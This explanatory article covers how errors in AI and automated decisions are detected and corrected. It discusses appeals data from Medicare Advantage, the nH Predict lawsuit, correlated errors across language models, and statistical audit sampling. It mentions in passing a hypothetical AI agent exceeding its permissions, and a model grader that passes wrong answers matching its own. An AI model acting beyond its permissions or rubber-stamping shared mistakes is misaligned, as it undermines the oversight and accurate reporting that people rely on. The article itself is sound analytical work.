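# Systematic ways to find and correct AI errors

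## What counts as an AI error and how errors come to light

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score loan applicants, advise doctors, write software and carry out long tasks on their own, and some of what they produce is wrong. Most institutions correct a mistake only after the person it affects notices it and complains. Systematic detection means finding errors by a procedure that runs whether or not anyone complains. The idea predates today's AI systems. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing before their benefits stopped, and the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw responded that fair hearings would not be enough to make decisions accurate and that agencies also needed what he called a quality assurance system. *System Errors and Due Process*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, retells his argument about human officials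 and extends it to software.

### Errors, incidents and near misses

An error is an output or action that a competent reviewer with the right information would judge wrong by the standard the system should meet. This definition does not depend on harm, so an approval or refusal can be correct or wrong regardless of whether it pleases or hurts the applicant.

Whether an AI system is judged to be in error can depend on the standard used, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The program scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts, where judges make the decisions. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities that disadvantaged Black defendants among people the program had wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing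 AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that an auditing tool could validate both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. Two honest auditors can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same records unless they agree on a standard first.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or breached a set limit, and a near miss is an event that could have done so. The OECD is trying to standardise these terms, and its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "AI hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. If an agent exceeded its permissions without doing any damage,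 the event would usually be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but a company that had set the limit might well log it as an incident.

Errors and incidents only partly overlap. Most wrong answers never harm anyone, while the OECD definition of an incident includes deliberate misuse, so a system can cause one while working exactly as its designers intended. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in the definition because small incidents can add up to a serious one. This matters for AI because a system may repeat a trivial overcharge a hundred thousand times.

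OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the potential to reoccur among the dimensions of harm, and the distinction between one-off and repeated errors matters most for finding errors. A one-off error comes from something in a single case, such as a smudged scan or a mistyped date, while a repeated error comes from a shared cause, perhaps a flaw in the model, its data or its instructions, that produces the same mistake in similar cases. The two look identical when only one case is examined. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), which did not involve AI, police arrested a man on a warrant that a court had recalled months earlier, because nobody had updated the database. A majority of the Supreme Court let the conviction stand, partly because the mistake was not "systematic error". The Volokh Conspiracy asks how the justices could be sure of that, which is a fair question because nobody can tell from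 one stale record whether others are stale without checking them.

### The reference decision, and why it may be missing

A reviewer needs a reference decision to judge whether an output is wrong. This is the answer that a careful reviewer gives to the same case. Sometimes later events show whether the output was right, as when a borrower defaults. But Vadlamani and colleagues list delayed or unavailable true answers among the basic difficulties of checking a system in use.

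A wrongly refused loan is the standard example of an error that stays hidden. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and accepts 4,000. In time it learns which of those 4,000 borrowers default, though a default does not prove an error, since a sensible loan can go bad. Some of the 6,000 refused applicants would have repaid, and refusing them was a mistake in hindsight, but the bank's records don't show who they were because none of them got a loan.

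When an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed, statisticians call it the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects it with verification bias, long studied in medical research, where doctors establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they chose to send for a definitive test. In lending, according to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), the missing outcomes distort both the training and the evaluation of a scoring model. Accuracy measured only on accepted customers may not hold for rejected applicants.

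One partial repair is to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from accepted ones who resemble them. This works if acceptance depended only on characteristics in the file, but not if the person deciding knew more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a judge who observes things that no algorithm sees in the record. Without further assumptions, its method yields only a range of possible values for the quantities of interest. Another repair uses a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision to lend. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable there or in a second, much larger application. He argues that none should be expected, because a lender selecting for repayment will already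 have used whatever predicts it. Lending to applicants picked at random would solve the problem, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* sets that case aside as irrelevant to credit scoring.

In some fields, no one can observe the true outcome for a whole class of cases, so expert opinion has to stand in for it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes can be observed. It applies the usual accuracy measures to cases whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it compares the model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it calls imperfect but clinically meaningful. Human reviewers can be much less reliable than this, so when one disagrees with a system, the mistake may be the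 reviewer's. In one test that The Volokh Conspiracy cites, people examining high-quality passport photographs made errors half the time.

### From error to correction

Finding an error does not put it right. Someone first has to flag it, then someone with the right information has to confirm that it really is an error, and then the institution has to change the result. The shares multiply:

*share of errors corrected = share detected × share of those confirmed × share of those fixed*

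Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors. People or programs detect 50 percent of them (500), reviewers confirm 80 percent of those (400), and the institution fixes 50 percent of the confirmed errors (200), so 20 percent of all the errors are corrected. Of the other 800, nobody detected 500, reviewers wrongly dismissed 100, and the institution acknowledged 200 but didn't fix them. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any process, human or automated. Perfect detection would raise the share corrected to only 40 percent, because reviewers would still dismiss some errors and the institution would still leave some unfixed. Fixing every confirmed error would also raise it to 40 percent, and may be easier.

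The share detected is the check's detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity. It should be read together with the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly flags. Suppose the 1,000 errors are among 100,000 outputs and the false alarm rate is 2 percent. The check then flags 500 real errors and 1,980 correct outputs, so its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are errors, is about 20 percent. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with four out of five flagged outputs may start to approve the fifth as well, which would lower the share confirmed.

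### Why errors go unnoticed

Complaints can start the correction process only if someone notices the error and has a reason to report it. With AI, these conditions often aren't both met. This is an inference from how people encounter these systems, not a measured frequency.

The affected person may not know that a system decided anything. A job applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether a model ranked them too low or a recruiter turned them down. Those who do know may be unable to find out how the system works or how often it errs. A federal lawsuit in Minnesota alleges that a private insurer used an AI model with a known error rate of 90 percent to override doctors' decisions about the care of elderly patients. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the company refused to give patients and doctors information about the tool, and that its author knows of no independent study of it. The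 90 percent figure is therefore only an allegation, and the company's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to measure the actual error rate.

Other users see the output but cannot tell whether it is correct. People often consult an AI system because they do not know the answer, and a wrong drug dose or an invented legal precedent can read as smoothly as a correct dose or a real case.

People have little reason to report errors that benefit them, such as an overpayment from a benefits system or a grading program's overly high mark on an essay. An office that learns of errors only through complaints will therefore hear about wrong refusals but hardly ever about wrong approvals, and it may conclude that its system is too strict when the system makes mistakes in both directions.

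Finally, there may be no person reading the output. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave, notes that businesses building on the model often do not monitor conversations in real time, and that some run automated pipelines with no human user. The problem is worse with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, so a mistake in the middle may show up only much later as an odd result, if at all.

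The institutions that run AI systems are better placed to look for errors. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams can typically inspect the model and its training data, while users and outside researchers see only inputs and outputs. Users do, however, encounter failures in everyday use that controlled tests miss. Institutions with internal access may also have little interest in using it to find errors. In the view of The Volokh Conspiracy, even large, well-funded government agencies lack incentives to audit themselves.

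### One model, many copies

A careless official affects one caseload, but copies of a flawed model repeat the same flaw in every office that uses it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's formal version of this worry from 2021, in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. That result concerns classifiers. A chatbot's replies vary with wording and chance, so its copies are more likely to share tendencies than exact mistakes. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations" and may therefore be harder to correct.

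Using models from different suppliers protects against errors less than one would hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, against about 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

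When hiring models are wrong about the same applicant, applying to another firm no longer helps. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a language model drawn at random from a pool, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, and the models' agreement about them would not be an error.

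Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects to such findings because what counts as "too much" agreement depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions are included. The objection is reasonable here, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and models with nothing in common might still choose them. Comparing models with random picking can therefore make their agreement look more excessive than it is. The tests also used multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have since replaced. For someone trying to catch errors, though, the cause of the agreement hardly matters. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answer itself, and it would do so whether the two models shared a supplier or only a tendency to make the same mistake.

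Repetition also has an advantage, because one discovery can expose a whole class of errors. New York's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret mixed DNA samples for prosecutors, and the government kept the code secret. After a defendant objected, a federal judge ordered its disclosure. Outside experts then found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the program, as The Volokh Conspiracy recounts. One objection thus ended the tool's errors in all future cases, whereas no single objection could correct a hundred human analysts with different habits. But somebody has to ask whether an error has a common cause, because an office that only corrects the complainant's file will keep making the same mistake. Somebody also has to find and redo the tool's past results, since withdrawing the tool doesn't correct them.

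### Two routes to an error

Complaint-driven detection relies on an affected person, a user or a bystander to notice an error and report it. The formal version is an appeal, in which an affected person asks someone with the power to change a decision about them to decide it again. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that change. It is not a reliable substitute for the error rate because it does not directly measure errors in decisions that nobody appealed.

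In systematic detection, the institution itself looks for errors, using five main mechanisms. In a random audit, reviewers make fresh decisions on a random sample of all cases, including those nobody questioned, so wrong approvals are as likely to turn up as wrong refusals. An automated reviewer is a model or program that checks another system's outputs or actions, and it can check far more of them than staff could. Statistical monitoring tracks a live system's figures for signs of drift, a change over time in its inputs or in how its outputs relate to the truth. A look-back review is an organised search of stored records for errors that went unnoticed when they happened. Mandatory incident reporting requires an organisation to tell an authority about incidents and, under some rules, near misses. It works only once somebody inside the organisation has noticed the event, so it depends on the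 other mechanisms or on a complaint.

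## How appeals find errors, and which ones they miss

An appeal corrects an error only if the wronged person learns of the decision, learns the reasons, files in time, gets a fresh decision and receives a remedy that still helps. Whether the appeal also helps anyone else depends on precedent, the effect of one ruling on later cases.

Medicare Advantage is a well-documented example from American health insurance. Under it, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people. They require approval in advance, called prior authorisation, for many costly kinds of care, and they can stop paying for a stay that has already begun. People and software both contribute to these decisions.

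### The steps of an appeal

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is the defendant in the Minnesota lawsuit over an allegedly error-prone AI model. The company's subsidiary naviHealth uses the model, called nH Predict, to forecast how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by the estate of Gene Lokken, Glennette Kell and six other plaintiffs, describes what they say happened when they appealed. The company denies that the model decides anyone's coverage.

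A person has to know about a decision before they can appeal it. Medicare requires nursing facilities to notify patients when their coverage is ending, but the notice can give little warning. Kell, who could not walk after emergency surgery on her leg, learned on 14 September 2023 that her coverage would stop on the 16th.

Without reasons, a patient can't tell whether the insurer made a mistake or which fact to dispute. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that patients in nursing facilities receive the detailed explanation of a denial only if they appeal, so they have to decide whether to appeal before they can read that explanation. The plaintiffs say that staff also refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary, and would not tell Kell which doctor had decided against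 her.

Some systems don't let people appeal the part of a decision that matters. When the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, replaced its 2020 exams with estimated grades, students could not appeal the elements that came from a statistical prediction, according to *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay in the online magazine Psyche. Where people can appeal, doing so takes time, health and paperwork, and often a doctor's help. Waiting can also be expensive. The plaintiffs could stay in the facility and risk owing the whole bill if they lost, or go home without treatment. Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, stayed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year.

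Whoever hears the appeal then has to examine the evidence again and have the power to reach a different answer. The complaint lists five levels of appeal: the insurer, an independent review organisation, a second look by the same organisation, an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. An organisation that reconsiders its own ruling may repeat it, and the plaintiffs say reaching the council often takes years. Lokken died while his appeal was pending.

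Patients who win an appeal may still receive care late or face another denial. UnitedHealth refused to authorise nursing care for Darlene Buckner after open-heart surgery. A hospital case worker appealed and won a day later, but Buckner had already gone home and needed a new referral, so she entered the facility about five days after leaving hospital. Kell won her first appeal on 27 September, but the company had sent her another denial the day before, and she lost when she contested its continued refusal to pay. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth issues new denials after successful appeals as a matter of policy. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, reproduces a letter in which two senators asked Humana, another large insurer, how many patients who won such appeals later received another notice ending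 their coverage.

Appeals often set no precedent. According to the complaint, the people who decide these appeals can restore one patient's benefits but cannot order an insurer to change how it uses a program. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually gives in when a case reaches a judge, so that no case ever gets to the council. An insurer could do this without a bad motive, since paying one claim is cheaper than fighting it. But the patient who gets paid has no reason to continue, and a fault that affects thousands of other files remains uncorrected.

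### From appealed denials to all denials

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows how few denials are appealed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, used figures that insurers must send to the federal government. In 2024 insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

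Insurers' use of automation varies, and KFF's figures do not separate decisions that involved software from those that staff made alone. Insurers told a Senate subcommittee that a human reviewer makes every final denial. But according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee documented ways in which employees may have been under pressure to follow the software's recommendation. The overturn rate therefore covers human and automated decisions in unknown proportions, so nobody can derive an error rate for AI from it.

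It is tempting to read 80.7 percent as the share of denials that were wrong. But 11.5 percent of 4.1 million is about 471,500 appeals, and 80.7 percent of those is about 380,000 overturned denials, which is only 9.3 percent of all denials. Insurers upheld another 91,000 or so, or 2.2 percent. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5 percent. Suppose for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Then:

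*share of all denials that were wrong = 9.3% + (88.5% × share of unappealed denials that were wrong)*

The appeals data are compatible with any overall share of wrong denials from 9.3 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.8 percent, if every one was wrong. If a tenth of the unappealed denials were wrong, for instance, the overall share would be about 18 percent. Narrowing the range takes evidence about denials that nobody contested, such as the random sample of 250 that the US health department's inspector general reviewed (HHS OIG, 2022). For the same reason, we can't tell from appeals alone what share of all wrong denials they catch.

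The range matters more because people choose whether to appeal, so the appealed cases may not resemble the rest. Two invented examples show how much difference this can make. In the first, an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 300 are wrong. Thirty percent of the wrongly denied patients appeal, as do 3 percent of the 700 rightly denied, which makes 90 justified appeals and 21 unjustified ones. In the second, 900 of the 1,000 denials are wrong, but only 10 percent of the wrongly denied patients appeal, along with 21 percent of the other 100. The result is again 90 justified appeals and 21 unjustified ones. If the appeal body always decides correctly, both insurers have an appeal rate of about 11 percent and an overturn rate of about 81 percent, very close to the real figures, although the second makes three times as many mistakes as the first.

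The self-selection could bias the results in either direction. Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors have more reason to appeal, which would make appealed denials more likely to be wrong than the average denial. The sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would hide some of the worst mistakes. The first effect may show in KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, the insurance the government runs itself. In 2022 patients and providers appealed 1.5 percent of denials of medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 percent of denials of ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent. Hospital outpatient services don't fit this pattern. Their appeal rate was lower than that of ambulance transport, at 6.6 percent, but so was their success rate, at 22.2 percent, so the type of service must also matter.

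An overturned denial also doesn't always show that the model or reviewer misjudged the request. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. Such a denial still counts as an error in the sense used here, since a reviewer with the right information would have approved the request. But retraining the model or the reviewer wouldn't have prevented it, because the information was missing. Other appeals succeed because the insurer would rather pay than argue, so their success is weak evidence that the denial was wrong.

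Upheld denials can be wrong too. Carol Clemens, another plaintiff, lost her appeal while she was unable to walk without help or speak more than a few words. The complaint says she went home, fell, and was in an emergency room with bleeding in the brain within a week. If her account is accurate, the insurer and the appeal body both made a mistake, yet her denial would count as correct in the statistics. Because appeal bodies can wrongly uphold or wrongly overturn denials, even the limits of 9.3 and 97.8 percent are uncertain.

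How insurers handle appeals also affects the overturn rate. In 2024 the rate ranged from 51.0 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) says this may encourage the insurer to look harder at the appeal than it did at the request. Privately managed plans in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, have no such automatic step, and they overturned 47 percent of appealed denials in 2025.

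The same brief gives a 2025 overturn rate of 67 percent for Medicare Advantage, which is not directly comparable with the 80.7 percent for 2024 because the figures come from different datasets. For 2024, KFF used counts that insurers across the whole programme had sent to the government. For 2025, it used percentages that the six largest insurers had posted on their websites, included only appeals of standard, non-urgent requests, and weighted the results by each insurer's membership. The weighting alone could lower the average. In 2024, Kaiser patients appealed only 1.6 percent of denials, so Kaiser's low overturn rate hardly affected the total. Under the 2025 method, the weight of Kaiser's rate depends on its membership, however few appeals the rate is based on. Because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, nobody can repeat the calculation of 9.3 to 97.8 percent for 2025.

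### The alleged 90 percent error rate

In their original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) over nH Predict, the estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff apply a reversal rate from appealed cases to all cases. They allege in the first paragraph that UnitedHealth knows its model "has a 90% error rate". The basis is paragraph 38, which states "upon information and belief" that insurers or judges reverse over 90 percent of patients' claim denials. That legal phrase means the plaintiffs believe the statement but do not claim firsthand knowledge of it.

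The sentence must mean 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed, not of all denials as it literally says, because the complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. By the complaint's figures, appeals reversed 0.18 percent of denials and upheld 0.02 percent, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. The 0.2 percent figure is also doubtful here, because it comes from a KFF study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and Medicare Advantage is a different kind of insurance.

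HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, has better numbers for one part of the field. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of those, including 97 percent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. By the same arithmetic as before, between 17 and 99 percent of all the denials at the 19 insurers were wrong. The inspector general concluded more cautiously that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, and that the result raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

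Overturn rates were lower for other kinds of care. A companion review from the same month found that insurers overturned 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals (MedCity News, 2026).

The nursing facility figures do not necessarily test nH Predict either. According to UnitedHealth Group, nurses and therapists at naviHealth stopped using the program for prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year before the month that the inspector general examined. The company also says that only physicians refuse coverage, and that they decide each case without relying on the program. But it acknowledges that staff use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue, so even by the company's account, the forecast can affect when a patient's coverage comes into question.

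A wrong denial is different from a wrong forecast. Suppose the program makes 1,000 forecasts, 100 of them contribute to denials, and 90 of those denials are wrong. If the other 900 forecasts were sound, the program's error rate would be 9 percent. Measuring the actual rate would require checking forecasts that didn't lead to denials. Comparing forecasts with actual lengths of stay wouldn't reliably show which forecasts were wrong, because a patient whose insurer stops paying on the predicted day may leave that day if they can't afford to stay.

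None of this shows that nH Predict is accurate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase is a good reason to look for errors, but it doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong. The court postponed the question of whether the program makes coverage decisions to a later stage. In August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the parties were still disputing what UnitedHealth could plead.

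### Errors in the applicant's favour

The appeals that KFF counted covered fewer than 1 percent of the year's 52.8 million decisions, and all the appeals concerned full or partial refusals. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full. If some of those approvals were mistakes, neither the patient nor the provider had a reason to complain, and the insurer or the taxpayer bore the cost. Other people challenge a wrongful approval only when it visibly harms them, as when a neighbour objects to a building permit.

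An institution that uses appeals to tune its system will therefore tend to push it toward approving more claims. Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims and makes 300 wrong refusals and 300 wrong approvals. Managers see many successful appeals and loosen the criteria until wrong refusals fall to 100, while wrong approvals rise to 700. Successful appeals drop by about two thirds, which looks like a big improvement, but total errors rise from 600 to 800. The change might still be worth making if a wrong refusal does far more damage than a wrong approval, as it often does in medicine. But managers can't judge whether it is worth making if they count only the wrong refusals.

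This blind spot matters most where an institution adopts AI specifically to stop improper payments. In January 2026, according to KFF, the US government began testing AI and similar technology for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, in six states and for services it considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse. Appeals may expose cases in which the new process refuses legitimate care, but they will reveal almost nothing about the improper claims it approves, which the test is meant to catch.

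The dispute over England's A-level grades in 2020 led to a broader objection to appeals. Universities base admission on these exams, but because of the pandemic, a data-driven process set the grades instead. Critics alleged that it favoured wealthier schools with fewer minority pupils. Psyche considers what individual appeals would do if that were true. Wealthier families are better able to appeal, so they would get more of their children's unfairly low grades corrected. Pupils whose grades were too high would keep them, and most of those pupils would be at wealthier schools. The appeals could therefore leave the results more unequal than the original grades, even if each appeal was decided correctly.

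Appeals might also add errors, because parents of pupils who deserved their low grades could persuade a human reviewer to raise the grades. The essay therefore argues for a right to a well-calibrated system, which a mandatory audit or an ombudsman would enforce.

The argument is sound but depends on its assumptions, and the essay offers no data on which families appealed or what happened to their grades. The essay also claims that adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, citing a line of research that began with the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. Its own example from Michigan suggests the opposite. A program called MiDAS flagged unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85 percent of the 40,195 findings it made without human involvement between 2013 and 2015 were false. When people worked with the program, about 44 percent were false, which is still a terrible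 record, though the two groups of claims may have differed.

Institutions can also reduce the inequality between appellants. The essay acknowledges that advocacy groups could help people who would otherwise not appeal, and a hospital case worker filed Buckner's appeal for her. Medicare Advantage goes further by automatically sending upheld denials to an independent reviewer, though someone must still file the first appeal. Measures like these would get reviews for more of the people a system has wronged, but they would not correct grades or payments that were too generous.

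### What the affected person adds

Despite these gaps, the affected person often knows things that no internal reviewer does. According to the complaint, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. It may have no field for whether a patient's husband can still lift her out of bed. Even a careful auditor who rereads the same incomplete file will probably confirm the refusal, but an appeal can give the decision-maker the missing fact or document. If many overturned denials result from missing paperwork, as KFF suggests they may, appeals catch errors that a check of the existing record would miss.

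An appeal can also force the institution to explain its decision. Under the Medicare rules, nursing facility patients are entitled to the detailed explanation only once they appeal. Lawsuits can force an institution to disclose much more. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and what the company's internal AI Review Board had done to oversee it. The order did not cover the source code. The families' complaints about their own denials may therefore reveal how the program affected other patients.

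Most importantly, a successful appeal binds the institution. When the review organisation ruled for Kell in September 2023, UnitedHealth had to reinstate her coverage for the period in dispute, even though she lost the next round. HHS OIG had evidence from 19 insurers but could only make recommendations to the federal agency that runs Medicare, which did not explicitly say whether it agreed.

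## Routine audits of randomly chosen decisions

Based on appeals data for 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that were wrong could be anywhere between 9.3 and 97.8 percent. Auditing a few hundred randomly chosen files can narrow such a range considerably, even when the estimate covers a million decisions.

### From a list of decisions to an error rate

Auditors begin with a complete list of the decisions a system made in some period. A decision missing from the list can't be selected, so an audit of logged refusals can't reveal applications that the system dropped without logging them. The list may also contain entries that aren't real decisions. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) started from 500 denials and excluded 70, including duplicate claims and bills that providers had submitted only to document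 a visit.

Auditors of a chatbot or an agent first have to decide what counts as one case. A conversation with 50 replies could be one case or fifty, and the error rate may differ greatly between the two. Teachers who plan lessons and programmers who write software also use the same model very differently, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, so a single error rate might describe neither group well. Auditors can keep a separate list of cases for each kind of use, but at a large scale they have to sort the records automatically, which introduces more errors.

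A computer draws the cases at random, and neither the auditors nor the staff who run the system should be able to swap an awkward case for an easier one.

The reviewer decides each case by the standard the system is meant to meet, without seeing the system's decision, because someone who has just read a confident refusal may look for reasons to agree with it. If the sample contains only refusals, reviewers already know what the system decided. Mixing in approvals solves this and also lets reviewers find wrong approvals.

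When the fresh decision differs from the system's, a second reviewer or a panel works out which was wrong. The estimated error rate is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of cases reviewed. Finally, the auditors compare the confirmed errors to see whether any share a cause.

### What a sample of 1,000 can show

Suppose a system has made a million decisions and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, are wrong, though nobody knows this yet. Auditors draw 1,000 cases and judge every one correctly. They should find about 20 errors, but by luck they might easily find 14 or 27. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The simplest formula is

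*p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)*

where *p̂* is the share of errors in the sample and *n* is the number of cases. For 20 errors in 1,000, it gives 1.1 to 2.9 percent. The formula works badly when errors are rare, and if the reviewers find none at all, it gives a range of exactly zero to zero. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

*[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96*

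This gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3.1 percent, so probably between 13,000 and 31,000 of the million decisions were wrong. The interval's width depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the caseload. A sample of 1,000 from 50 million decisions would give practically the same interval, while halving its width would take about four times as many reviews.

The audit corrects hardly any errors by itself. If the institution fixes all 20, another 19,980 remain. Finding a cause that several errors share can lead to many more corrections. Suppose 8 of the 20 errors happened because the system misread the same form. That suggests about 8,000 such errors in the full million decisions, with an interval of roughly 4,000 to 16,000, and staff can search for the form and redo those decisions. Researchers have used US veterans' appeals to study whether sampled reviews also improve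 later decisions.

Rarer causes may escape the auditors altogether. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *n* gives the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error:

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when errors are rare. An error rate of 2 percent requires 149 cases, 0.1 percent requires 2,995, and one in 100,000 requires almost 300,000. By the same reasoning, if a single fault produced 500 of the million decisions, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them only about 39 percent of the time.

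If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 1,000 with no errors, the limit is 0.3 percent, so a million decisions could still include up to about 3,000 errors. That may be good enough for a system that sorts office mail, but not for one in which a single error can kill someone.

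### Sampling risky cases more heavily

Auditors often have some idea where errors are more likely, perhaps in unusual applications or in a region that recently changed its forms. They can draw more of those cases than their share of the caseload, provided they correct for it afterwards. To do so, they weight each error by the inverse of its chance of selection:

*estimated number of errors = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over all the errors found*

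Suppose half of the 20,000 errors are among 50,000 unusual applications, where the system is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the other half are among the remaining 950,000. The auditors draw 500 cases from each group. An unusual application has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each error found there counts as 100. An ordinary application has a 1 in 1,900 chance, so each error counts as 1,900. The auditors can expect to find about 100 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, for an estimate of 10,000 + 9,500 = 19,500 errors, or 1.95 percent. Without these weights, they would divide 105 by 1,000 and report an error rate of 10.5 percent, about five times the true rate.

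The auditors now have 105 errors to learn from instead of 20, for the same number of reviews. In this example, the margin of error on the overall rate stays at about 0.87 percentage points. But the estimate for ordinary applications is based on about five files with errors, and one error more or less changes the estimated total by 1,900. The auditors would measure the overall rate most precisely by drawing about 170 unusual cases and 830 ordinary ones. That would cut the margin to about 0.72 points but find only about 43 errors. The better division depends on whether the institution mainly needs to know how often its system errs or why.

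The weights work only if every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Auditors who review only unusual applications may find many errors, but they cannot estimate the error rate for the whole caseload.

### The inspector general's review of insurance denials

The 2022 review by HHS OIG applied most of this procedure to real decisions. The denials it examined came from insurers' staff and conventional claims-processing software, and the review did not measure the accuracy of any AI model.

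The inspector general's office collected all 282,830 denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. It drew 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay for care that providers had already delivered, of which 247 and 183 remained after exclusions. The office stratified the sample, dividing the list into groups and drawing from each separately. It drew 50 of the 5,177 prior authorisation denials from the two insurers with the most, so each sampled denial stood for about 104. It drew 120 of the 2,514 from the nine insurers with the fewest, so each stood for about 21. The office did this to avoid burdening the biggest insurers with requests for files, but the weighting works the same way as it does for risky cases.

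Medical billing experts checked each case against the coverage rules, and physicians also reviewed the 162 cases that depended on medical judgement. They concluded that 13.3 percent of the denied prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 percent interval of 8.9 to 19.3 percent. Of the denied payment requests, 18.1 percent had met both Medicare's rules and the insurers' own billing rules, with an interval of 11.7 to 26.8 percent. The 13.3 percent corresponds to 1,631 denials in one week, or about 85,000 a year if every week were the same.

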